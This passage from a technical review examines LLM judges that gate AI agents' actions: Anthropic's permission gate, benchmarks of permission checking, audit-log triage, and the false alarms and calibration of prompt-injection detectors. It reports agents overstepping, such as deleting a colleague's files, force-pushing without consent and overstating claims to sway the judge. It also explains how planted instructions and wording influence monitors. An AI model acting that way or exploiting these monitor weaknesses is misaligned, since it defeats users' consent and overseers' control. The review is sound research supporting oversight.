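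Adding the agent's text and the tool results also made the judge worse on a set of real cases in which agents had overstepped. Anthropic thinks a shorter record is easier to read and leaves the agent less room to influence the decision. An agent might write that a target is "definitely agent-owned" when it has only guessed, and a web page or file it reads might contain instructions from an attacker. The test set had only 52 actions and Anthropic gives no figures for this comparison, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

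If the user never mentioned "job abc123", a judge that does not see tool results cannot tell whether the agent found that ID in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation because leaving out tool results protects the judge from instructions planted in them. It has since given the judge a few facts that do not depend on the agent's account, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains work that a command would discard.

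Outside text can cause false alarms even when it does not deceive the monitor. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tested AgentWatcher, a monitor that reads the text which most influenced an agent's action, on 24 authorised actions and 24 matching unauthorised ones. When the outside text agreed with the user, the monitor flagged 4 of the authorised actions and 21 of the unauthorised ones. When the text conflicted with the user, it flagged all 48 actions. It seems to have treated the conflict as a sign of attack, whether or not the user had authorised the action.

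Anthropic also examined the 17% of overreaching actions that its complete gate let through. In most of the misses it examined, the judge had correctly identified the danger, such as a force-push or a deletion, but was wrong about whether the user had consented to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the judge treated this as permission to force-push. In other cases it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the judge's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

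The ambiguity that causes these misses also causes false alarms. Users who type "clean up the PR" do not all mean the same thing, so a judge that reads it generously will allow some force-pushes that the user did not want, and one that reads it strictly will block some that the user did want.

### Could a stronger model infer permission?

An experienced colleague can often tell from the circumstances whether an action is permitted. Models can sometimes do this too, and it is reasonable to expect that better ones will learn to do it more often. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to assign a cloud role with full administrative control. The judge caught the mismatch from the request itself, without needing a ticket or an organisation chart.

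Good models can also apply permissions accurately when they are given the evidence. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, wrote 50 scenarios in which the operation stays the same and only the evidence of permission changes. For instance, a refund is allowed while an employee's delegated authority is active and forbidden once someone has revoked it. Each scenario has two allowed versions and two forbidden ones, so a judge that always gives the same answer gets half of them wrong. Two of the eight judges tested were right on all 160 test cases. One was an open model with 27 billion parameters, much smaller than the largest models available.

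The other successful judge did worse on a second set of requests, which came with formal access policies. It denied 174 of 767 lawful requests, including an employee's request to see an expense claim she had submitted. The 27-billion-parameter model denied only 10. A better model can therefore avoid many false alarms when the permission is in the text but takes some reasoning to find.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting branches. They compared every action that reached the agents' permission gates with an answer key listing the permitted targets. In one task, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files within a certain range. The key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request did not say so.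 The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the gate approved the action.

Yang and colleagues then sent each product's recorded actions to a stronger judge from the same company. Approvals of forbidden actions rose from 77 to 82 of 84 for Codex and from 25 to 26 of 35 for Qwen Code. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage of the check, and the product treats a refusal as a block. Claude Code's false alarms rose from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 authorised actions.

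Stronger models did not help, mainly because 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the earlier tool results. When Yang and colleagues added a statement of the permitted environment, owner and component to each request, the ordinary judges missed 8% to 26% of those 132 actions, depending on the product, down from 67% to 92%. False alarms also fell, from between 10% and 42% of authorised actions to 2% or 3%. Simply making a judge more lenient or more strict could not have reduced both errors.

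In the same study, before the researchers stated the rules, adding tool results and details of the targets cut false alarms from 25% to 16% across ten model settings but left misses about the same. After they stated the rules, tool results cut misses from 9% to 2%. Tool results helped most when an agent cancelled a job by its number, because only an earlier result showed whose job it was. These findings do not contradict Anthropic's decision to leave tool results out, since none of the results in this test contained planted instructions.

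The benchmark was built to be ambiguous, so the rules are probably missing more often in it than in ordinary work. The added statements came from the answer key, and a real administrator would write less complete ones. Even with these statements, one tested model blocked 38% of authorised actions, about as many as without them, so supplying the rules does not remove every false alarm.

Siu and colleagues also found that errors remained after authorisation information was supplied, in this case to models that act as agents and decide whether to carry out a request. They tested 135 pairs of scenarios, and the two scenarios in each pair differ only in who is asking or what that person may do. Without this information the two scenarios are identical, and models got both right only 5.8% of the time, through random variation in their answers. With it, they got both right 49% of the time, almost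 entirely because they refused more of the unauthorised requests. They still failed to complete 37% of the authorised requests, sometimes because they ran out of turns, but often because they treated the resource as too sensitive or wrongly reported that an authorisation was missing. Jing and colleagues' results suggest that a separate judge with only one decision to make can do better.

A stronger model can therefore help when the request itself shows whether the command was authorised, when the permission is in the record but hard to follow, or when an attacker has disguised the command. It cannot infer a rule that nobody wrote down, or determine whether a ticket exists in a system it cannot read. A model that can look up the ticket has an advantage, but this comes from the extra evidence rather than from better reasoning about the command.

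The stolen session is harder still to judge, because the intruder is typing as the administrator and can write the message asking for the grant and quote a real ticket number. The user's messages resolve many cases of agents overstepping, but here they are no evidence of permission. The judge would need evidence the intruder cannot fake, such as confirmation from Lopez's manager through another channel.

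When the text cannot settle a case, a monitor should say so. Xu gave monitors that option on cases where TV was 0, but they used it only 12.6% of the time. Otherwise they mostly followed a fixed tendency to approve or block. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, approved 98% of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the harmless responses.

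## How wording, instructions and training make judges too suspicious

A judge can flag harmless work even when it has all the relevant information about authorisation. It may react to a word or file name that attackers often use, follow instructions that push it toward finding fault, or apply an association it learned from unrepresentative examples. Researchers can separate these causes from missing information about authorisation by keeping the activity the same and changing only how they present it or which judge evaluates it.

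### Suspicious names in system logs

In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested five language models on audit logs, an operating system's records of programs started, files opened and network connections made. Their benchmark, AuditBench, has 51 scenarios. They staged 25 on their own Windows and Linux machines and took 26 from OpTC, a public DARPA dataset. Fifteen of the 51 contain only harmless activity.

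The models had four tasks. One was triage, in which they decided whether a log showed an attack or a false alarm. In the other three, they looked for signs of persistence (arrangements that let an intruder back in later), lateral movement (moving from one machine to another) and data theft, respectively. Because the logs were too long for some models, Anand and colleagues cut them into chunks of about 400 lines and had the models judge each chunk separately. The table combines the results for the staged and DARPA scenarios.

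| | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage: attacks caught, of 10 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Triage: harmless chunks flagged, of 166 | 15 (9%) | 12 (7%) | 134 (81%) | 133 (80%) | 24 (14%) |
| Lateral movement: found, of 24 | 2 | 5 | 11 | 12 | 5 |
| Lateral movement: false alarms | 3 | 12 | 45 | 41 | 19 |
| Persistence: found, of 9 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
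| Persistence: false alarms | 3 | 8 | 42 | 25 | 18 |
| Data theft: found, of 7 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Data theft: false alarms | 3 | 4 | 37 | 18 | 5 |

Outside triage, the false-positive rates look tiny because Anand and colleagues divide false alarms by the number of log lines, more than 70,000 for each task. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate for persistence was 0.06%, yet 42 of its 50 alarms were false.

The triage scoring also favours suspicious judges. A model gets credit for an attack if it flags any chunk of that scenario, and a judge that flagged 80% of chunks at random would flag at least one of five chunks more than 99.9% of the time. The two Gemini models' perfect recall in triage is therefore weak evidence that they recognised the attacks.

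In one harmless scenario, a user does routine system administration from the command line, updating software packages, checking storage, creating files and inspecting running processes. The log fills four chunks. The Gemini models each flagged 18 of the 21 chunks from the five staged harmless scenarios. Only three chunks went unflagged, so each model must have flagged at least one of the administrator's four. GPT-5 flagged 3 of the 21 chunks, and GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 flagged none, although GPT-5 mini also missed three of the five staged attacks.

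The models had to explain their verdicts, and Anand and colleagues read the explanations for the 19 false alarms raised by at least four of the five models. In 18 of them, the explanations relied heavily on the names of files, programs or scheduled tasks. GPT-5 mini took the name "login_keys_64bit.bat" as a sign that a script was capturing credentials. Gemini 2.5 Pro called a scheduled task named "clear_logs" the "most damning evidence", although clearing logs is also routine maintenance. In 17, the explanations cited the sequence of events, such as one program starting another, and some also cited a lot of activity in a short time.

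Four of the 19 are debatable. DARPA's labels count them as harmless, but they include disabled system integrity checks and changes to Outlook's anti-spam settings, which some security teams would want to investigate.

A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict. Renaming the files and running the models again would test directly whether the names affected the verdicts. Most of the excess suspicion in AuditBench was also specific to particular models, since 350 false alarms came from only one or two models each, outnumbering the shared errors.

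### Log format, model size and prompts

Anand and colleagues also gave the models the five staged harmless scenarios both as the operating system's raw log and as a condensed version, in which each line describes one program acting on a file, another program or a network connection. The table above uses the condensed version. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 86% of the condensed chunks but only 6% of the raw ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 86% and 22%, and GPT-5 flagged 14% and none. The activity was the same in both formats, so missing authorisation cannot explain the difference.

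Llama 4 did better with the condensed logs than with the raw ones on all four tasks, so the raw format was not better for every model. The models raised 75 false alarms on the scenarios they read in both formats, and only one of these appeared in both.

Longer excerpts also seem to cause more false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 67% of harmless condensed chunks at 200 lines and 100% at 1,600 lines, though there were only seven chunks at the longest setting. A longer excerpt gives a judge more chances to find an odd name.

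Larger models were not reliably less suspicious. On the harmless DARPA logs, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini each flagged 12 of 145 chunks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116 and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 115. In these two families, the developer mattered far more than the model's size.

Prompts had a large effect on some tasks. Anand and colleagues tested two sets of prompts. The second set described attackers' methods in more detail, listed common harmless causes such as temporary files, and asked for step-by-step reasoning. It also had the models rate suspicion as low, medium or high, and only "high" counted as an alarm. With the second set, GPT-5 mini's F1 on data theft (a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall) rose from 0.12 to 0.62 and Llama 4's from 0.04 to 0.40, mainly because false alarms fell.

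They credit most of the improvement to the added detail, but the new prompts changed several things at once. The researchers had also revised the prompts after studying false alarms in some of the test scenarios, so the gains would probably be smaller on new logs. For triage, where they found nothing to clarify, the second prompt raised Llama 4's F1 from 0.17 to 0.45 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.22 to 0.13. When they also counted "medium" ratings as alarms, most models raised more false alarms, often without catching more attacks.

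### Trigger words

Tests of prompt-injection detectors isolate the effect of wording more directly. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that a model reads, such as an email or a web page. Most of the detectors are classifiers much smaller than a general-purpose LLM. Their error rates are therefore a poor guide to a large judge's, but their mistakes are easier to trace.

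*InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduced an early test called NotInject. Li and Liu listed words that are much more common in attacks than in ordinary requests, such as "ignore", and had three people with security expertise check the list. A language model then wrote 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of the words. The four open detectors they tested each flagged more than 40% of these sentences. In one example, a detector from ProtectAI flagged a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning in some code.

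In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) removed the trigger words from the 113 sentences that had three, to measure how much the words themselves contribute.

| Detector | Flagged with trigger words | Flagged without them |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (Meta) | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

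The trigger words account for most of Prompt Guard 2's false alarms and over half of ProtectAI's. They account for almost none of Deepset's, because that detector flags nearly everything. Li and colleagues also report that trigger words raise false alarms by up to 49 percentage points, but that figure comes from comparing the NotInject sentences with a different set of prompts, so the removal test is better evidence.

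One of their example trigger words is "sudo", the Linux command that runs another command as administrator. A detector that treats the word as a sign of attack will be biased against privileged operations in general.

People who work in security use many of the same words as attackers. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, collected 872 harmless prompts on security and related topics from public datasets. Their best detector had an F1 of 0.99 on ordinary test data but flagged 31% of these prompts. The prompts were chosen for their subject, so that rate is higher than the detector would show on ordinary traffic. They also trained a simpler detector that gives each word a weight. Words such as "disregard", "directives", "internal" and "hidden" strongly raised its estimate that a prompt was an attack. It gave an 85% probability of attack to a request for help writing instructions that would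 make a legal research tool resist manipulation.

A text with no trigger words can also set off a detector through its form. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen detectors on the text that tools return to an agent during harmless tasks. One of them, PIGuard, gave the same scores on every input as InjecGuard, which Li and Liu had trained specifically to stop reacting to trigger words. They fed InjecGuard each item in its vocabulary separately, noted which ones it wrongly flagged as attacks, and trained it on harmless sentences containing them.

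In Liu's test, PIGuard gave the message "Password updated." an attack score of 1.00, the maximum. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, it flagged 30% of harmless tool outputs, enough to interrupt 60% of the tasks. On a related set of outputs, removing the field names that tools put before each value cut PIGuard's false-positive rate from 20% to 6.7% and hardly changed the share of attacks it caught. Its training data consisted largely of prompts and documents, so it probably included few short confirmations from tools.

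Newer guard models do much better on the original test, NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports no false alarms from LLaDA-Guard or ShieldGemma, which screen for harmful content in general. Granite, another such model, flagged 1.8% of sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. These models may do better partly because they are insensitive to prompt injections. In Shire and Kim's tests, two general safety classifiers flagged only 15% and 18% of harmless security-related prompts, but they also caught only 37% and 42% of injections.

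### Instructions that push a judge to find fault

Changing a judge's instructions can make it more suspicious of the same text. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models as monitors on 3,010 samples. The samples come in pairs, with one harmless and one misbehaving response to the same or nearly the same task. In some pairs the misbehaviour is a safety or permission violation, such as harmful advice or insecure code. In others the model abandons a correct answer to agree with a hint, or exploits a loophole in how its work is scored.

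Models that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms. The correlation between the two rates was −0.54, so differences in miss rates account for about 29% (r²) of the variation in false-alarm rates. Some models are quicker to flag responses, but others are better at distinguishing misbehaviour from legitimate responses.

Yang and colleagues compared two prompts. With the direct prompt, the judge decides only whether the response contains misbehaviour. With the evidence prompt, the judge must also give the type of misbehaviour, its severity and exact quotations that support the verdict. The results below are for safety and permission violations.

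| Monitor | False alarms, direct prompt | False alarms, evidence prompt | Misses, direct prompt | Misses, evidence prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 29% | 37% | 49% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47% | 69% | 1% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | 66% | 6% | 1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 52% | 47% | 14% | 4% |

The evidence prompt raised DeepSeek-V3's false alarm rate by 22 percentage points and lowered its miss rate by one point. Yang and colleagues suggest that the prompt encourages judges to read too much into text that contains something easy to quote. Many of these samples begin with a harmful request, so even a good response may mention a weapon or a crime. A judge that has to provide a quotation can quote that mention and treat it as misbehaviour. The same could happen with privileged operations, because there is always a command to quote, such as one that deletes a branch or changes a role.

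The prompt's wording may matter as much as the quotations. The judge has to identify any misbehaviour or "misbehavior-driven features" that *could* reduce safety, which is a broader task than in the direct prompt. The judge can also rate severity as "minor", and a minor finding still counts as misbehaviour, whereas a low or medium rating in AuditBench did not count as an alarm.

The required answer format also puts the verdict before the quotations, so a model that doesn't reason privately first outputs "true" or "false" before it writes any evidence. The expectation of having to find something may therefore raise suspicion more than the act of quoting does. Yang and colleagues did not test a prompt that added only the demand for quotations, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

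The evidence prompt did tell judges to be conservative, not to speculate and to report no misbehaviour if the evidence was insufficient. This may have helped Qwen3-14B, which had fewer misses and fewer false alarms with the evidence prompt, but false alarms still rose for the other three models. In security, "conservative" can mean either accusing only on strong evidence or blocking when in doubt.

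Giving a judge labelled examples can also make it more suspicious. Adding a few examples to GPT-4o-mini's prompt cut the share of safety and permission violations it missed from 49% to 19%, but raised its false alarm rate from 29% to 54%. Some designers deliberately accept more false alarms to catch more violations, as Anthropic did when it instructed auto mode's quick first stage to err toward blocking.

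These false-alarm rates are not a direct estimate for administrators' work, because the benchmark contains mostly answers and code and few commands run on real systems. For the harmful questions, the "harmless" response is the one that human raters preferred, and some of those responses may have deserved a flag.

### What a judge learns from lopsided examples

Developers often adapt a model to security work by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples labelled as harmful or harmless. If a word or other surface feature is much more common in the harmful examples, the model can reduce its training errors by relying on that feature. For a judge that used a single feature, the odds it learned would be

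learned odds of an attack = (attack examples / harmless examples) × P(feature | attack example) / P(feature | harmless example)

Suppose half of a judge's training examples are attacks, and "override" appears in 10% of the attacks and 0.1% of the harmless examples. The judge learns that a text containing "override" is 100 times as likely to be an attack as not. Now suppose it reads administrators' commands, where 1 command in 10,000 is hostile and "override" appears in 10% of both hostile and legitimate commands. The word no longer helps to tell them apart, so the true odds that a command containing it is hostile are about 1 to 10,000. The judge is too suspicious because attacks were more common in its training data than they are among these commands, and "override" was more strongly associated with them.

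Li and colleagues argue that training does little to teach even a large model about intent if a simpler feature predicts the labels just as well. Their clearest example involves the position of text rather than security vocabulary. They took models trained to resist prompt injections, using attack examples in which the planted instruction usually came at the end, and gave them two harmless exam questions in a row. A Llama 3 model trained with StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second, while the original model refused only 4% of the second. The trained model seems to have learned to treat text near the end of a prompt as suspicious.

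Other research on excessive refusals shows how such training affects models' responses to technical language. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested defence-trained models on 61 harmless samples. Models trained with StruQ refused about 70% of samples that contained trigger words, including documentation on how to override a default timeout. Models trained with SecAlign refused 3% to 7% of samples with trigger words in ordinary contexts but 45% to 65% of those that also used security terms, even though their training had included harmless security documentation labelled as safe.

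The size of the effect depends on the test. On the NotInject sentences with three trigger words, Li and colleagues found that models trained with these two methods refused between 0% and 16%. One of the original models already refused 7%, so the defence training did not cause all of those refusals.

Adding harmless examples that look like attacks can correct the bias, but only for text similar to the new examples. Shire and Kim added 419 such examples to their training data. The best detector's false-positive rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on test prompts written in the same style, but stayed at 31% on security-related prompts from public datasets.

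AutoMonitor-Bench shows how strongly the choice of training examples can affect a single model's judgements. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on different kinds of misbehaviour and tested each copy on several kinds.

| Training examples | Insecure code: missed | Insecure code: false alarms | Loophole use in code: missed | Loophole use in code: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
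| None added | 15% | 40% | 43% | 47% |
| Secure and insecure code | 0.3% | 3% | 90% | 1% |
| Answers swayed by hints | 6% | 76% | 15% | 79% |

Training on code made the monitor almost perfect at recognising insecure code, but it also made the monitor pass nearly everything in the other coding test, harmful or not. Training on answers swayed by misleading hints instead nearly doubled false alarms on code. Results for the smaller Qwen3-4B were similar. When Yang and colleagues trained that model on all their data, its false alarms fell overall, but it missed 70% of loophole use in code, up from 49% before training.

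A judge fine-tuned on known attacks could therefore do very well on similar cases but be too suspicious, or too lenient, about everything else. To find out which, a company would have to test the judge on its own administrators' work.

### Judges that rarely flag harmless work

Excessive suspicion is common in these tests, but it varies by model. In AutoMonitor-Bench, GPT-oss-120b and Grok-4-Fast had very low false-alarm rates, and Grok-4-Fast was also among the models with the best balance between false alarms and misses. Some of the smallest models also raised few false alarms, but mainly because they flagged little overall.

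Judges also did well at finding data theft. GPT-5 found all seven thefts in AuditBench with three false alarms, and on the DARPA logs GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini each found both thefts with no false alarms. Theft may be easier to recognise because it leaves a concrete trail of a program reading or compressing files and then sending them to an outside machine. Persistence is harder to tell from ordinary administration, since a scheduled task or a new account can serve either purpose. However, seven thefts are too few to estimate recall precisely, and the Gemini models raised 18 and 37 false alarms on the same task.

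Training a detector on text that resembles tool outputs also helps reduce false alarms. In Liu's comparison, a Horizon-Labs detector trained on such text flagged none of AgentDojo's harmless outputs and 0.7% of those from a second benchmark, which simulates customer service. With its threshold set to flag 1% of harmless outputs, it caught 82% of the attacks in AgentDojo and all of those in the second benchmark. Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the part of the training data that could be checked. The attacks were fixed in advance, so attacks tailored to the detector would probably get past it more often.

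Most of the general-purpose models in these studies are now old. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4 date from 2025, and GPT-4o-mini from 2024. The two general-purpose judges in Liu's October 2026 test, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, also date from 2024. Newer models may rely less on names and trigger words, but no published results from AuditBench or AutoMonitor-Bench show whether they do. The closest evidence for a current model is Abbasi and colleagues' test of Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose false-positive rate depended heavily on the benchmark.

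## Whether a judge's confidence scores can be trusted

Many systems act on a judge's confidence score as well as its verdict. Canale's SOC model, for example, closes an alert when it is confident enough that the activity is benign. If the judge is right less often than its scores imply, this rule will close alerts that someone should have investigated. When a judge is overconfident that harmless operations are attacks, its false alarms score as high as its correct ones, so raising the threshold removes few of the false alarms.

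### Measuring calibration

A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the operations it scores at 0.8 for harm should be harmful.

| Score for harm | Operations | Hostile | Share hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 20% |

A reliability diagram plots the score on the horizontal axis and the share that turned out to be hostile on the vertical axis. A calibrated judge's points lie on the diagonal. Here the point for 0.2 lies on the diagonal and the point for 0.9 lies well below it, so the judge is overconfident when it gives high scores. Real judges give many different scores, so researchers group similar scores into bins and plot the average of each bin.

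Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |share hostile − average score|

In the example it is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. Many studies use the same formula to compare the judge's confidence in its verdict with the share of verdicts that are correct. A score of 0.2 for harm then counts as a "harmless" verdict with 80% confidence. The result for these ten operations is again 0.15.

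The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a hostile operation and 0 for a harmless one:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (score − outcome)²

The example judge's Brier score is 0.245. Lower is better, and a judge that always answered 0.5 would get 0.25.

A judge can have a perfect ECE and still be useless. If it gave all ten operations a score of 0.4, its ECE would be zero because 40% of them are hostile, but the scores would not help identify which ones. If the example judge gave scores of 0.6 instead of 0.9, its ECE would also be zero, but its Brier score would be 0.20, compared with 0.24 for the useless judge, because it still separates the two groups.

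*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) splits the Brier score into these components:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much the share of hostile cases differs between bins. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate. For the example judge, reliability is 0.045, resolution is 0.04 and uncertainty is 0.24. *Probability calibration*, a guide from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, warns that a lower Brier score may therefore come from better separation rather than better calibration.

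### Three sources of confidence

Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared three ways to obtain a model's confidence. The simplest is to ask for a number along with the verdict. Another is to read the probabilities the model assigns to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). If *l* is the model's raw score for each answer, the probability of a flag is

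P(flag) = e^l(flag) / (e^l(flag) + e^l(pass))

They also ran the same question ten times with some randomness and used the share of runs that gave the most common answer as the confidence score. If a judge flags an operation in seven of ten runs, its confidence is 0.7.

A confidence score stated by a judge is text that the model writes, so instructions can influence it. One alert judge in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) is told to reserve a confidence of 0.8 or more for verdicts that the evidence directly supports, so its scores will partly reflect how it interprets that instruction. Token probabilities avoid this problem, but some developers hide them. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, could not obtain them for GPT-5.4 mini. Measuring agreement across repeated runs works with any model but costs several times as much, and a judge that makes the same mistake every time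 will appear completely confident.

### Most judges are overconfident

Hu asked six general-purpose open models to flag about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven safety datasets. The items include prompts, answers and statements about groups of people, but not administrators' commands.

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated confidence |
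|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.126 | 0.088 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.168 | 0.105 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.195 | 0.086 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.197 | 0.166 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.127 | 0.040 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 | 0.189 |

All six models were overconfident. For every model, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probability, but token probability was better at ranking verdicts by how likely they were to be wrong.

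Llama-3.1-8B was overconfident almost entirely on harmless items. Its expected calibration error was 0.730 on those and 0.030 on harmful ones, so its high scores were little help to a reviewer in telling false alarms from correct ones. OLMo-2-7B had one of the lowest calibration errors but missed more than half of the harmful items. Hu also calculated that if people reviewed the least confident half of each model's verdicts, Gemma's error rate on the remaining half would be 8.4%, down from 17.3% overall, while OLMo's would still be 24.7%.

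Four dedicated guard models were better calibrated on average than the general-purpose models. Their mean ECE was 0.13, compared with 0.205, on datasets with no known overlap with the guard models' training data. The guard models also raised fewer false alarms, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%.

Earlier guards were overconfident too. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guards on twelve datasets. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.144 for users' prompts and 0.114 for models' responses. Calibration was worse when attackers disguised harmful prompts. On these prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 0.93 but an ECE of 0.349. In *Safety Reconstructed*, the newer LLaDA-Guard had an average ECE of 0.0875, while Qwen3Guard, one of the strongest classifiers,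 made more of its errors with over 90% confidence than LLaDA-Guard did.

A second model can estimate the probability that a guardrail's verdict is correct, but these estimates may also be unreliable. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested such estimators on security guardrails. The lowest expected calibration error on unfamiliar datasets was 0.206, although the estimators still ranked correct verdicts above incorrect ones fairly well.

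In a test unrelated to safety, Tian and colleagues had 14 models pick the correct answer in each of 350 pairs. When the models stated their own confidence, the expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.12 for Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, 0.39 for GPT-4o and 0.74 for Mistral-Nemo. Estimating GPT-4o's confidence from ten repeated answers or from its token probabilities gave even higher errors. Mistral-Nemo was right only 20% of the time, far below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the test probably used a stricter scoring rule, which would have increased the measured overconfidence.

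Most of these models are small or old. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on 200 questions unrelated to security and found that newer models were not always better calibrated. Two had better Brier scores than the human tester, but several did worse than a calibrated guesser. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chances of resolving each of 87 open mathematical conjectures. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, but it resolved only 10.3% of the conjectures. This result shows that a highly capable model can be badly overconfident on an unfamiliar task, although predicting success on a conjecture is very different from judging a command.

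### Whether reasoning first helps

Hu also tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason before answering. Its ECE was 0.109, compared with 0.368 for the ordinary version, and it flagged 16.5% of harmless items instead of 84.8%. However, it missed 20.8% of harmful ones, up from 7.7%. The extra training may have changed the model in other ways, so reasoning may not explain all of the improvement.

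*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models were better calibrated than comparable models that do not reason, but forcing them to reason for longer did not reliably improve calibration further. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth asked models to judge how confident experts are in claims about climate and health, and found that longer reasoning made the models more overconfident. Models that reasoned without searching were right 48.7% of the time, compared with 89.3% for a model that could search for evidence. For a security judge, looking up a change ticket would probably help more than thinking longer about the command.

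It also matters whether the judge is asked for its confidence before or after it reasons. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence before reasoning estimates whether the model will be able to solve the problem, while confidence afterwards estimates whether a particular answer is right. An alarm threshold needs the score given after reasoning.

### What a score means when attacks are rare

Even perfect calibration on a benchmark does not carry over to a company's systems if the base rate of attacks is different. Half of the cases in Yang and colleagues' AutoMonitor-Bench are harmful, as in Safety-Flag. Researchers balance benchmarks this way to give misses and false alarms equal weight and to prevent a judge from scoring well by flagging everything. But the confidence scores of a judge calibrated on such a benchmark are suited to a setting where half of the cases are attacks.

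The correction follows from the odds form of Bayes' theorem. Let s be the judge's score, b₀ the benchmark's base rate and L the likelihood ratio of the evidence behind the score. If the judge is calibrated on the benchmark, then

s / (1 − s) = b₀ / (1 − b₀) × L

In service the base rate is b, and the odds of an attack are b / (1 − b) × L. Solving the first equation for L and substituting gives

odds in service = s / (1 − s) × (1 − b₀) / b₀ × b / (1 − b)

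A score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 that an operation is harmful. When half of the benchmark is harmful, the benchmark's base odds are 1 to 1, so dividing by them leaves the score's odds unchanged. If 1 in 10,000 operations in service is harmful, the base odds there are 1 / 9,999. Multiplying by 19 gives odds of 19 / 9,999, or a probability of about 0.19%.

| Score on a half-harmful benchmark | Probability at 1 in 100 | Probability at 1 in 10,000 |
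|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.95 | 16% | 0.19% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 9% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 50% |

At the lower base rate, all the useful distinctions are between scores very close to 1, and a judge that gives its confidence in tenths cannot make them. For example, when a miss is as bad as 500 needless checks, the 0.2% cut-off for answering alarms corresponds to a benchmark score of about 0.952, but the judge's nearest available scores are 0.9 and 1.0.

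The correction assumes that only the base rate differs between the benchmark and real use, so harmful cases must be similar in both, and so must harmless ones. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) gives a way to detect when this assumption is false. A change in the base rate alone doesn't affect how well the judge ranks harmful cases above harmless ones, so if that ability changes, something else has changed. The assumption often fails for privileged operations. For example, Abbasi and colleagues' simple detector flagged hard harmless runs more than three times as often as ordinary ones.

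The formula also does not correct existing calibration errors. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that an error in the log-odds stays the same size when the base rate changes. Suppose a judge scores a group of benchmark cases at 0.95, but only 80% of them are harmful. The true odds are 4 to 1 instead of 19 to 1, so the probability in service should be 0.04%, but the formula gives 0.19%. The odds are nearly five times too high both on the benchmark and in service.

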